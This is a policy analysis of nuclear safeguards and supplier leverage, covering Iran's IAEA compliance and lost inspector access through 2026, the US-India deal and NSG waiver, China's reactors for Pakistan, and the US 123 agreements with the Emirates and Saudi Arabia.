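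In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Hiding the construction was not a breach, because Iran still followed the pre-1992 rule on when to report a new plant. Inspectors then uncovered breaches. Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without declaring it, and had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran. Iran refitted the workshop's rooms before letting inspectors take samples, but the samples still showed traces of enriched uranium.

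Inspectors proved Iran's breach after somebody else had told them where to look. The same thing happened in 2009, when American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had admitted the plant's existence to the IAEA a few days earlier. Fifteen years passed between Iran's first purchase and the exposure of Natanz, and safeguards may have slowed Iran by forcing it to work in small, hidden workshops. But Libya's experience suggests that unreliable parts would have caused much of that delay anyway.

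### Applying the protocol and dropping it

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and began applying it at once, without ratifying it. It stopped doing so in February 2006, when the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Because Iran had never brought the protocol into force, its government could end inspectors' extra access with an announcement. The Council then passed six resolutions, several of which imposed sanctions, but Iran kept installing centrifuges.

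The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers gave Iran sanctions relief in exchange for limits on its nuclear program and inspections. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep a stock of no more than 300 kg. It applied the Additional Protocol again from January 2016. Inspectors could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuge rotors, which the protocol does not provide for. This closed a gap in ordinary safeguards, because a state needs uncounted centrifuges to build a secret enrichment plant.

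The IAEA confirmed in its reports that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. The United States left the deal anyway in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits one by one. The deal had relied on the threat of losing sanctions relief. That threat had little force once Iran had lost most of the relief without cheating.

In February 2021 Iran dropped the protocol again, along with the 1992 rule on early reporting of new plants. In June 2022 it removed the deal's monitoring equipment. IAEA (2025) said that the agency had lost its record of centrifuge production as a result and would not be able to restore it. Even if inspectors regained access to every known plant, they could no longer be sure how many centrifuges Iran had made.

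### After the attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), Western officials suspect that uranium traces from these sites come from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003. Iran denies having sought a weapon. On the day of the finding, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined in nine days later.

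Until the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA could describe Iran's stock of enriched uranium in detail. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock just before them at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The 440.9 kg contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. By November 2026 the agency had not seen any of this material for 17 months, although it aims to detect diversion of such material within a month.

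Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. It agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo that September but cancelled the agreement in November, after the Security Council reinstated its six earlier resolutions on Iran. The remaining inspections in Iran stopped when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In early June the agency regained access to one site, the Bushehr power station.

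Bushehr is an exception. Russia completed the reactor, supplies its fuel and has agreed to take the used fuel back. The IAEA lists ten other facilities that the 2025 attacks did not damage, so bomb damage cannot explain why only Bushehr was open to inspectors. Iran may let them in because refusing could put Russia's supply at risk, or equally because the visits reveal very little. The access is also fragile. No inspections took place anywhere in Iran between that June visit and the Board's September meeting, though The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that inspectors had been back to Bushehr by November.

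Diplomacy has not restored the rest. In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached an interim deal under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The deal left the nuclear programme itself to two more months of talks. President Donald Trump said Iran had accepted inspections "long into the future", but Tehran said it had made no decision on IAEA access (Sim, *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms*, 2026). By 19 November the talks were deadlocked.

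On 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report the country to the Security Council. The IAEA's Statute requires such a report, but the Board had kept postponing it to give Iran time, according to the United States, Britain, France and Germany in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considered Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto it.

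Iran has instead suffered sanctions and bombing, a far heavier penalty than North Korea faced in 2003. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but it also caused inspectors to lose nearly all their knowledge of the program. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA's November report, in which the agency said it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

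Iran now argues that inspection is dangerous. In a statement that month, it said nothing guaranteed that inspectors' findings would be kept from the United States, which could use them to choose targets. The four Western governments reply that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards. They are right about the law, but Iran's fear is not absurd, because IAEA member states have bombed it. That fear makes inspection a much greater burden than the staff time and the risk to trade secrets alone would.

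In September, members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By late November, several such bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders, the head of a parliamentary committee said in RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, its safeguards agreement would lapse three months later, and the IAEA would lose its legal claim under that agreement to look for the missing uranium.

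## Exceptions for India and Pakistan, 2005 to 2026

India had little foreign nuclear supply after suppliers adopted the full-scope rule in 1992, but it still refused to open its whole programme to inspectors. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan did the same within weeks. The NPT recognises only countries that exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so suppliers still treated both as non-nuclear-weapon states. Both would have had to give up their bombs to meet the full-scope rule.

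### The bargain of July 2005

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen civil nuclear trade. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to persuade other suppliers to adjust their rules. India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol for them. It also promised to keep its moratorium on nuclear testing and not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it.

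India did not offer to limit its arsenal. Both sides had agreed that the purpose was "not to constrain India's strategic programme", according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). India wanted to be treated like the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which choose the plants they open to inspectors.

The separation plan followed in March 2006. India had 22 ordinary power reactors running or under construction, and it offered 14 of them for safeguards by 2014:

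- Four that were already under safeguards, two at Tarapur and two in Rajasthan.
- Two that Russia was building at Kudankulam, in the south, under an agreement from 1988.
- Eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each.

The share of this generating capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 percent. The Congressional Research Service (2006) put the gain at eight reactors, presumably because the terms of Russia's sale already required safeguards on the two Kudankulam reactors.

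Eight other power reactors stayed outside safeguards, as did two breeder reactors at Kalpakkam. (A breeder makes more fissile material than it burns.) India kept the sole right to decide whether any future reactor was civil. It would also leave a plant with no military work off the civil list if the plant stood on a larger site of strategic importance. India did agree that in 2010 it would close CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 test.

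India also wanted protection against another cutoff like the one at Tarapur. The United States promised to help it build a fuel reserve to cover any interruption in supply over the lifetime of its reactors. If supplies still failed, the two governments would call together friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. In the compliance test, a fuel reserve reduces the loss that follows a breach, so the United States was helping India withstand the main penalty suppliers could impose.

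### The safeguards agreement and the waiver

The IAEA's Board approved a safeguards agreement with India on 1 August 2008, and it took effect in May 2009. The agreement is item-specific, like India's earlier ones, and began with no list of plants. It covers a plant once the IAEA receives India's written notice. India described the safeguards as permanent but had also insisted on a right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped arriving. Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*, noted that nobody had clarified what those measures were. In 2018, a member of parliament asked how India could leave safeguards in the national interest. The government answered that the agreement had "adequate provisions for termination" of safeguards at a given plant, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Facilities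 Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018).

The U.S. Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006. It let the president waive parts of American law for India after certifying that seven conditions had been met, including that the NSG had agreed by consensus to permit the trade. The group, then 45 governments, met in Vienna in September 2008. Six of them openly opposed the exemption, and the peace organisation WILPF accused the United States of strong-arming them. On 6 September all 45, including China, allowed the exemption.

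The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) permits members to sell India reactors, fuel and dual-use goods for civil plants under IAEA safeguards. Members must tell one another each year what they have approved. The text lists India's promises, including its moratorium on nuclear tests, as steps it took "voluntarily", and bases the new policy on them. If India tested again, any member could call for consultations and the group would have to decide what to do, but the text does not say that trade would stop.

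Under the 1978 Act, a nuclear test would normally end US exports, while other suppliers could carry on selling. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned in August that this difference would put American firms at a severe disadvantage, but Congress approved the US-India agreement that October.

India's Additional Protocol came into force only in July 2014. It covers an agreed list of civil plants, according to World Nuclear News' *India's Additional Protocol comes into force* (2014). Such protocols are usually meant to help inspectors find undeclared nuclear work, but that purpose has little meaning in a country that openly keeps a weapons programme outside inspection.

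### Was the exception worth making?

Supporters could point out that thirty years of American refusals, and sixteen years of a common rule among suppliers, had not led India to accept any more inspections. The waiver would open eight more reactors to inspectors. It would also give suppliers access to a large market and bring the United States and India closer together, which both governments valued partly as a counterweight to China.

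The number of reactors is less impressive than it sounds, because item-specific safeguards show only that a particular reactor is not contributing to weapons, and others may be. The Belfer Center paper *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* makes the related point that the plan left India with a third group of plants, civil but uninspected, alongside the inspected civil plants and the military ones. Outsiders cannot see clearly how this group is linked to the other two.

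The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Critics had two main objections. The first was that the waiver was unfair, because India had refused the condition that nearly every other buyer had accepted but would still receive nuclear exports. The second was that imported uranium could help India's weapons programme even if suppliers tracked every tonne to a civil reactor. India's mines could not supply enough uranium for all its reactors, but if imports fuelled the safeguarded ones, India could send its own uranium to the uninspected ones, including those that make plutonium for weapons.

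The mechanism is real, but how much it added to the arsenal is unknown. A government that wants bombs will fuel its weapons reactors first and let its power stations run short, so the imports probably did more to increase electricity output than weapons plutonium. But India no longer had to choose between the two. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page estimates that India holds about 9.9 tonnes of plutonium from uninspected power reactors, give or take 5.3 tonnes, against 0.4 tonnes under safeguards. Even the low end of that range is more than 500 significant quantities of 8 kg each. The panel does not count the uninspected plutonium as directly available for weapons, and India has probably put about 2 tonnes into breeder fuel. The larger breeder at Kalpakkam, which the separation plan kept outside safeguards, started its first chain reaction in April 2026, according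 to the Press Information Bureau (2026).

### What India opened and what it bought

India kept its schedule, and the fourteenth reactor on its list came under safeguards in December 2014. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020) lists 28 plants, of which 20 are power reactors. Four of the six reactors beyond the original 14 are Indian designs that no foreign seller had built, so no supplier's contract required inspectors there. India most likely offered them to gain access to imported uranium. This is some of the best evidence that offers of supply can lead a country to accept inspections one plant at a time. But India kept the older reactors it had reserved outside safeguards, and at the end of 2018 there were still eight operating reactors outside, as many as the 2006 plan had left out.

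India imported about 18,843 tonnes of uranium between the financial years 2008-09 and 2024-25, according to the Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. Electricity from imported uranium rose from 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009-10 to 39.2 billion in 2024-25. Suppliers that had insisted on the full-scope condition dropped it for India. Canada, which had argued for that condition in the 1970s, resumed uranium exports to India in 2015. Australia said in 2008 that it would not sell uranium to India, but in July 2026 the two governments settled the arrangements for long-term exports, as IANS's *Pact with Australia paves way for India's nuclear power projects* (2026) reported.

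American companies had still not sold India a reactor by September 2026. The obstacle was an Indian liability law of 2010, not safeguards. The law let the operator of a nuclear plant recover accident compensation from its suppliers, and foreign companies judged the risk too great. An insurance pool set up in 2015 did not reassure them, according to CSIS's *Back in Play*. In December 2025 parliament replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which removes that right unless the contract provides for it. The government was still consulting on draft rules in August 2026. Westinghouse, which has discussed six reactors at Kovvada for years, told NDTV that the new law was "good enough". By September it was still in discussions, though it hoped to have 18 reactors in India by 2047, according to Business Today's *Westinghouse plans 18 nuclear power plants in India by 2047* (2026).

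Russia is the only foreign country that has started building new reactors in India since the waiver. India's nuclear market also grew far less than forecast. In 2009 India's state nuclear company aimed for 60 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2032, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. By early 2026 India had 8.78 gigawatts and expected about 22 by 2031-32. The United States had spent three years and used considerable influence to secure the exception, but other countries made most of the sales.

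### China's reactors for Pakistan

Pakistan wanted the same exemption and did not get it, but it could still get reactors from China. In 1991 China agreed to build a reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and in May 2004, just before joining the NSG, it contracted to build a second. The 1992 rule does not apply to agreements a supplier made before adhering to the guidelines, so other members accepted that China could finish the second unit.

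China then built more reactors in Pakistan. Two at Chashma began operating in 2016 and 2017, two much larger ones near Karachi followed in 2021 and 2022, and construction of a fifth Chashma unit started at the end of 2024. China argued that its older cooperation agreement with Pakistan also covered the later sales. American officials replied that China had disclosed only certain projects when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that any others needed the group's consent.

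Outsiders cannot fully settle the argument, because the governments have not published the agreement and the NSG meets in private. China's reading is strained, although it has some textual support because the exemption refers to "agreements" as well as contracts. If a general promise to cooperate can cover reactors that nobody had ordered or designed when it was made, any supplier with an old framework agreement could sell under the exemption indefinitely.

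The NSG had no means of deciding between the two readings. Each member decides on its own licences, and the group takes no collective decisions on them, according to its own description in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The group also works by consensus, so China would have had to agree to any finding against itself. China was not breaking the NPT either, because the treaty requires safeguards only on what a supplier sells. The IAEA inspects the Chinese reactors in Pakistan under item-specific agreements, but the reactors that make Pakistan's weapons plutonium remain closed to inspectors.

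China had supplied Pakistan since before it joined the group and had its own strategic reasons to continue, so the Indian waiver probably did not cause these sales. But the waiver made the sales harder to oppose, because by 2010 the United States was asking China to uphold a condition that the United States had persuaded the group to lift for India.

### The dispute over Indian membership

The 2008 waiver let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no say in the rules. India's foreign minister had welcomed the decision as the return of "full civil nuclear cooperation", but the text left enrichment and reprocessing exports subject to the ordinary guidelines. In 2011 the members rewrote those guidelines to require NPT membership for these exports, which ruled India out.

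India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that members first agree on how to treat any applicant outside the NPT. Several other members also wanted common criteria before admitting any one country. The NSG's list of factors for new members includes belonging to the NPT, to one of several regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, or to an equivalent agreement, and India belongs to none of these. Its supporters answer that members must consider these factors but can still admit a country that doesn't meet them, and that France helped found the group while outside the NPT.

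The deadlock has lasted ten years. The group still had 48 members in the spring of 2026, and that June India was collecting expressions of support. Slovakia offered a "constructive approach", according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Both sides care so much because the group decides by consensus. Once inside, India could block any later rule it disliked and keep Pakistan out for good.

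### How the two exceptions affected the condition

The waiver left the full-scope rule in force for everyone else, and members have reported their sales to India at every regular meeting since. In return, India admitted inspectors to reactors it would otherwise have kept closed to them. The waiver weakened the expectation that a state would never benefit from refusing the condition, but the damage seems to have been limited so far. No NPT member has left the treaty to follow India's route, which would require building a bomb, enduring decades of refusals and then winning over every supplier. However, the waiver gave states that had already accepted comprehensive safeguards a good argument against new demands such as the Additional Protocol.

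China did not need anyone's agreement and required only item-specific safeguards from Pakistan. Because China claimed an exemption and did not openly reject the rule, the other members could still treat the rule as intact. This made little difference to Pakistan, which could withstand the other suppliers' refusals because China provided reactors, fuel and loans. The requirement for full-scope safeguards cannot induce Pakistan to accept wider inspection while that supply lasts.

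The suppliers have little left to offer India in exchange for putting its remaining reactors under IAEA safeguards, because it can already buy reactors and uranium. India now mainly wants membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but China has insisted that it first sign the NPT, which India will not do.

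## United States agreements from the Emirates to Saudi Arabia, 2009 to 2026

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has never made an Additional Protocol a condition for buying ordinary reactors, but the United States could still ask its customers for one in its 123 agreements. The 1978 law on these agreements does not require the protocol, and it lets a buyer enrich or reprocess American-supplied material if the United States consents. From the 2000s, US negotiators asked for more than the law required. The United Arab Emirates accepted all of the additional terms in 2009, while Saudi Arabia resisted them until the United States dropped the request.

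### The gold standard

Under the strictest terms, which American officials call the "gold standard", the buyer permanently gives up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory and brings an Additional Protocol into force. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the Saudi agreement, uses the phrase only for giving up enrichment and reprocessing, but notes that members of Congress often include the Additional Protocol. No rule shared by supplier countries requires a buyer to give up the two technologies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 guidelines restrict what its members sell, but a buyer can still build an enrichment plant of its own design.

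Only two of the 26 agreements the United States has in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet the standard, according to the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026). Other close partners got easier terms. Japan has advance American consent to reprocess its used fuel, and South Korea may enrich to below 20 percent if a joint commission approves. Jordan already had an Additional Protocol but refused to renounce enrichment, and its talks with Washington stalled. In 2013 Jordan chose Russia's Rosatom to build its first power reactors, but it later dropped the plan.

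The protocol has been much easier to obtain. The United States has asked its partners to adopt it since George W. Bush's presidency, and only Argentina and Brazil have not done so. Menton points this out to correct the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who had apparently claimed that only two partners had accepted the protocol. But this is weak evidence of how much American supply can achieve, because partners such as Japan and the Euratom countries had their own reasons to adopt the protocol.

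### Why the Emirates accepted

The Emirates had offered most of these terms before the United States could demand them. In April 2008 the Emirati government published a nuclear policy that renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing and promised to sign the protocol. The 123 agreement, which took effect on 17 December 2009, made the renunciation binding.

The Emirates probably gave up little with this renunciation. It had no enrichment programme, and a country with a handful of reactors can buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it. It also needed to improve its reputation in Congress, because A. Q. Khan's network had shipped centrifuge parts through trading companies in Dubai. Accepting strict terms early let it start buying quickly.

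Ten days after the agreement took effect, a group led by the South Korean company KEPCO won the order for four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast, for about $20 billion. It beat a French group and an American-Japanese one, so the strictest terms the United States had ever obtained did not bring an American company the main contract. The 123 agreement still mattered for the sale, because KEPCO's reactor derives from an American design and the American company Westinghouse supplied parts of it.

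The Emirates insisted on terms no less favourable than those the United States gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons, and the United States agreed. If another such state gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement. The clause does not automatically release the Emirates from its commitments, but a concession to Saudi Arabia could lead the United States to make one to the Emirates too.

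### The reporting rule in the 2020 defence act

In December 2019 Congress wrote a weak form of the protocol condition into law. Congress cannot begin its review of a 123 agreement until the president sends it a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the legal criteria. Section 1264 of the defence act for fiscal year 2020 bars the president from sending that statement for a country without an Additional Protocol. The president can waive the restriction by reporting to Congress on the decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The report must arrive 90 days before the statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*.

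A determined president therefore has to wait three months and give reasons, but does not need anyone's permission. As a senator, Marco Rubio had written a stricter bill with Senator Edward Markey that would have held Saudi Arabia to both halves of the gold standard, but it did not pass. In 2026, as Secretary of State, he co-wrote the official memorandum to the president on an agreement that contained neither half.

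### Saudi Arabia's refusal

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated over the text of an agreement in 2012 and 2018. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2020 that the talks had made little progress. According to its findings, quoted in Eurasia Review's *Prospects For US-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, the obstacles were the Additional Protocol and the limits on enrichment and reprocessing.

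Saudi officials were open about wanting to make nuclear fuel. In 2019 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said, "We want to go for the full cycle," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. The usual economic argument for this is weak because, in a 2022 survey, the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency judged Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. The Saudi government has also argued that the gold standard treats NPT members unequally, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*. That is true because the treaty does not forbid enrichment for peaceful purposes, and Washington had not asked Japan or South Korea to renounce it permanently.

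Saudi Arabia was a different kind of buyer because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said in 2018 that it would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. There is no evidence that the country has broken its NPT obligations, but it was slow to accept ordinary inspection. Its comprehensive safeguards date from 2009, and until 2024 it kept them in the simplified form meant for states with little or no nuclear material, although an Argentine company had by then built it a research reactor.

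Saudi Arabia also had other possible vendors. It asked four state-controlled companies, Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and KEPCO, to bid for two 1.4-gigawatt reactors at Duwaiheen, near its borders with Qatar and the Emirates. American companies had earlier competed for the same order, according to the Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia Aiming for Complete Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, but Westinghouse could not deliver a reactor without a 123 agreement. Other suppliers have generally not asked for the same assurances as the United States, and Russia had been willing to sell reactors to Egypt, which had no protocol. KEPCO was a less independent alternative because its reactor is based on an American design, which gives the United States some say over exports.

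In November 2025 President Trump and the Saudi crown prince announced a framework that would make American companies the kingdom's nuclear "partners of choice". That month the administration sent Congress its Section 1264 report, confirming that it had dropped its demand for an Additional Protocol. Jim Risch and Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, both said an agreement should meet the gold standard.

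Wright signed the 123 agreement on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz signed it two days later. The administration sent it to Congress in a letter dated 24 August. The submission also included the text of a separate safeguards agreement, the public and classified versions of the proliferation assessment, and two confidential side letters.

### What inspectors could see

Saudi Arabia would accept a bilateral safeguards agreement with the United States instead of an Additional Protocol, on top of its existing comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA would carry out the inspections. Its Board of Governors must approve the arrangement, which must be in place before the two countries start any nuclear work together.

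The extra inspection applies at "covered sites". Any enrichment, reprocessing or fuel manufacture under the 123 agreement has to take place on one, as does related research and the conversion of uranium into the gas that enrichment plants use. Saudi Arabia must send the IAEA a first set of declarations within 180 days and update it every year. They cover:

- A list of the covered sites, with the use and contents of each building where the two countries cooperate.
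- Fuel-cycle research at those sites.
- The manufacture of nuclear equipment connected with the agreement.
- Nuclear goods imported from the United States, where they are, and any exports of covered items.
- Plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

Inspectors can then visit a covered site to check that the declarations are correct and complete. They must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, as under the protocol. They can also take environmental samples at specific locations. If an American company built a fuel plant in Saudi Arabia, inspectors could enter the neighbouring buildings, which they could not do at Tuwaitha in Iraq. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has spoken of "added layers of very stringent verification", which seems a fair description of the arrangements at a covered site.

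Elsewhere, the Saudi agreement omits most of the additional rights. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists what inspectors could do under a protocol but not under this agreement. The list includes visiting uranium mines and mills, and research sites with no nuclear material, such as a workshop developing centrifuges. It also includes wide-area sampling for traces of undeclared work, but that omission matters less because the protocol itself allows such sampling only after the IAEA's Board has approved the procedures.

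The most serious gap is access to places Saudi Arabia has not declared, which a protocol would let inspectors request. Under the bilateral text, if a visit to a covered site leaves a question unresolved, the two governments will "immediately consult with the Agency" on how to settle it. The Arms Control Association infers that Saudi Arabia would not have to open any other site. Menton is more cautious and calls the point unclear, since implementing arrangements still have to fill in the details. The Arms Control Association's reading looks more likely, because the text requires only consultation, and governments that wanted to grant the wider right could have copied it from the protocol.

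The Saudi government declined to comment on news reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al Uyaynah, according to the public proliferation assessment. It denied other reports that it had worked with China on a plant to process uranium ore. Either set of reports may be false. An Additional Protocol gives inspectors a routine way to find out, while under the Saudi agreement the IAEA would have to rely on an invitation or on a special inspection, which North Korea refused in 1993.

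The arrangement is close in coverage to the item-specific safeguards of the 1960s, because the extra access applies to what the United States supplies and not to the whole country. If Saudi Arabia bought a fuel plant from China, inspectors there would have only their ordinary rights, unless China asked for more. The arrangement makes cheating at an American-supplied plant riskier, but a government that wanted a bomb would have good reason to work elsewhere.

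### The enrichment study

The 123 agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, but it sets out how the two countries could agree to enrichment by Saudi Arabia. They would begin a two-year joint study when the agreement takes effect. Saudi Arabia could then enrich uranium covered by the agreement, initially to no more than 5 percent, if both governments agreed in writing. The limit could rise to 20 percent after a further study, whereas the 2015 deal limited Iran to 3.67 percent.

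The United States would keep control of restricted data, such as centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a "black box", an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia that Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff near the machines. The United States has never given enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, even in a black box. A black box would protect the centrifuge design much better than the plant itself. The Arms Control Association warns that a Saudi government could seize the plant if relations broke down, and that knowledge could leak during the study or through the declarations the IAEA needs.

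The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that if the study recommended against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. The details may be in the side letters. If the report is right, the agreement would delay Saudi enrichment rather than prevent it, and the bilateral safeguards would presumably not cover a plant built without the United States.

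Trump has said that "There will be no enrichment of material!" Wright was less absolute, saying that a country without a reactor had no near-term reason to enrich. Menton also doubts that the study could justify a Saudi plant on commercial or security grounds. She still finds the concession unnecessary. Every 123 agreement already requires American consent before a partner enriches material supplied under it, and few describe how the partner might obtain that consent.

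### What Washington asked for instead

The agreement contains a new demand on the buyer about where it places its orders. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with the American nuclear industry and "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. A company qualifies if it holds or has applied for a US nuclear licence, or has certain funding or authorisation from the US Department of Energy. The two governments can add any other company in writing, so the list could include foreign vendors. One side letter reportedly gives American companies exclusive rights.

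According to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), the reactors would be Westinghouse AP1000s, and the project would be worth tens of billions of dollars over a 30-year agreement. Two Canadian companies, Cameco and Brookfield, own Westinghouse. Real exclusivity could also help enforce safeguards, since a country that relied on one supplier would lose more by violating them. But the public text does not say how long any exclusivity lasts or what would happen to the bids for Duwaiheen. American companies have sold no reactors to India since the 2008 waiver, so the Saudi agreement may not lead to orders either.

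Trump added another condition the day after announcing the deal, writing that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the Emirates, Bahrain and others recognised Israel. The agreement does not mention the accords, and neither did Trump when he approved it a week earlier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the Saudis would wait for the administration to give way. The administration sent the agreement to Congress unchanged in August, but White House officials still insist that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins. Saudi officials have avoided arguing about the condition. A buyer could reasonably conclude that a supplier may impose further conditions even after the buyer has accepted those in the agreement.

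### Is this better than no agreement?

The administration says the agreement will bring money to American industry and keep high standards. U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents it as the basis for a partnership lasting decades, and the public proliferation assessment finds that it "contains strong nonproliferation terms". Supporters also argue that refusing would only hand the Saudi market to Russia or China. Heritage Foundation's *Navigating the Rough Terrain of a U.S.–Saudi Arabia Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement* had earlier made much the same argument, calling the gold standard misguided and probably unacceptable to the Saudis. The nuclear analyst David Albright thinks an agreement that gives the United States real leverage over Saudi enrichment may be the least bad outcome if the Saudis would otherwise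 turn to a partner like Pakistan. JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race* reports his view but argues that it is too optimistic.

The strength of this argument depends on what Saudi Arabia could get elsewhere, which differs for reactors and enrichment. Four foreign vendors were ready to sell it reactors, and at least Russia would have done so without a protocol. Washington's retreat on the protocol is therefore understandable, even if it was a mistake. No one was offering an enrichment plant. Russia and China have not supplied the technology to the kingdom despite their nuclear cooperation with it, and Rosatom prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, which it could not do if the customer made its own. Both countries also belong to the NSG, whose 2011 guidelines call for a protocol before such a sale. Pakistan is outside the group and might supply the technology,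 but on the available evidence Washington conceded more on enrichment than competition required.

Even on reactors, the Saudis' alternatives may have been less attractive than they looked. They had talked to the United States for more than a decade without signing a contract for a large reactor with anyone else. They may have wanted an American agreement badly enough to accept more inspection. Or they may have been in no hurry because they had oil, or have valued the agreement mainly as part of a wider security relationship. The United States might have learned which explanation was right by insisting on the protocol for another five years, but it would have risked losing the order.

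Critics worry at least as much about other buyers. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emirates will now want looser terms, which their agreement entitles them to seek. The administration aims for 20 nuclear deals around the world, according to PBS News' *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, and each of those governments can read the Saudi text. So can Iran, which has long refused restrictions that do not apply to other states. Pressing Iran to accept a protocol will be harder once the United States has waived one for Saudi Arabia. The agreement has critics on the right as well as the left. One at the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), urged Congress to block it for watering down safeguards and failing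 to contain enrichment.

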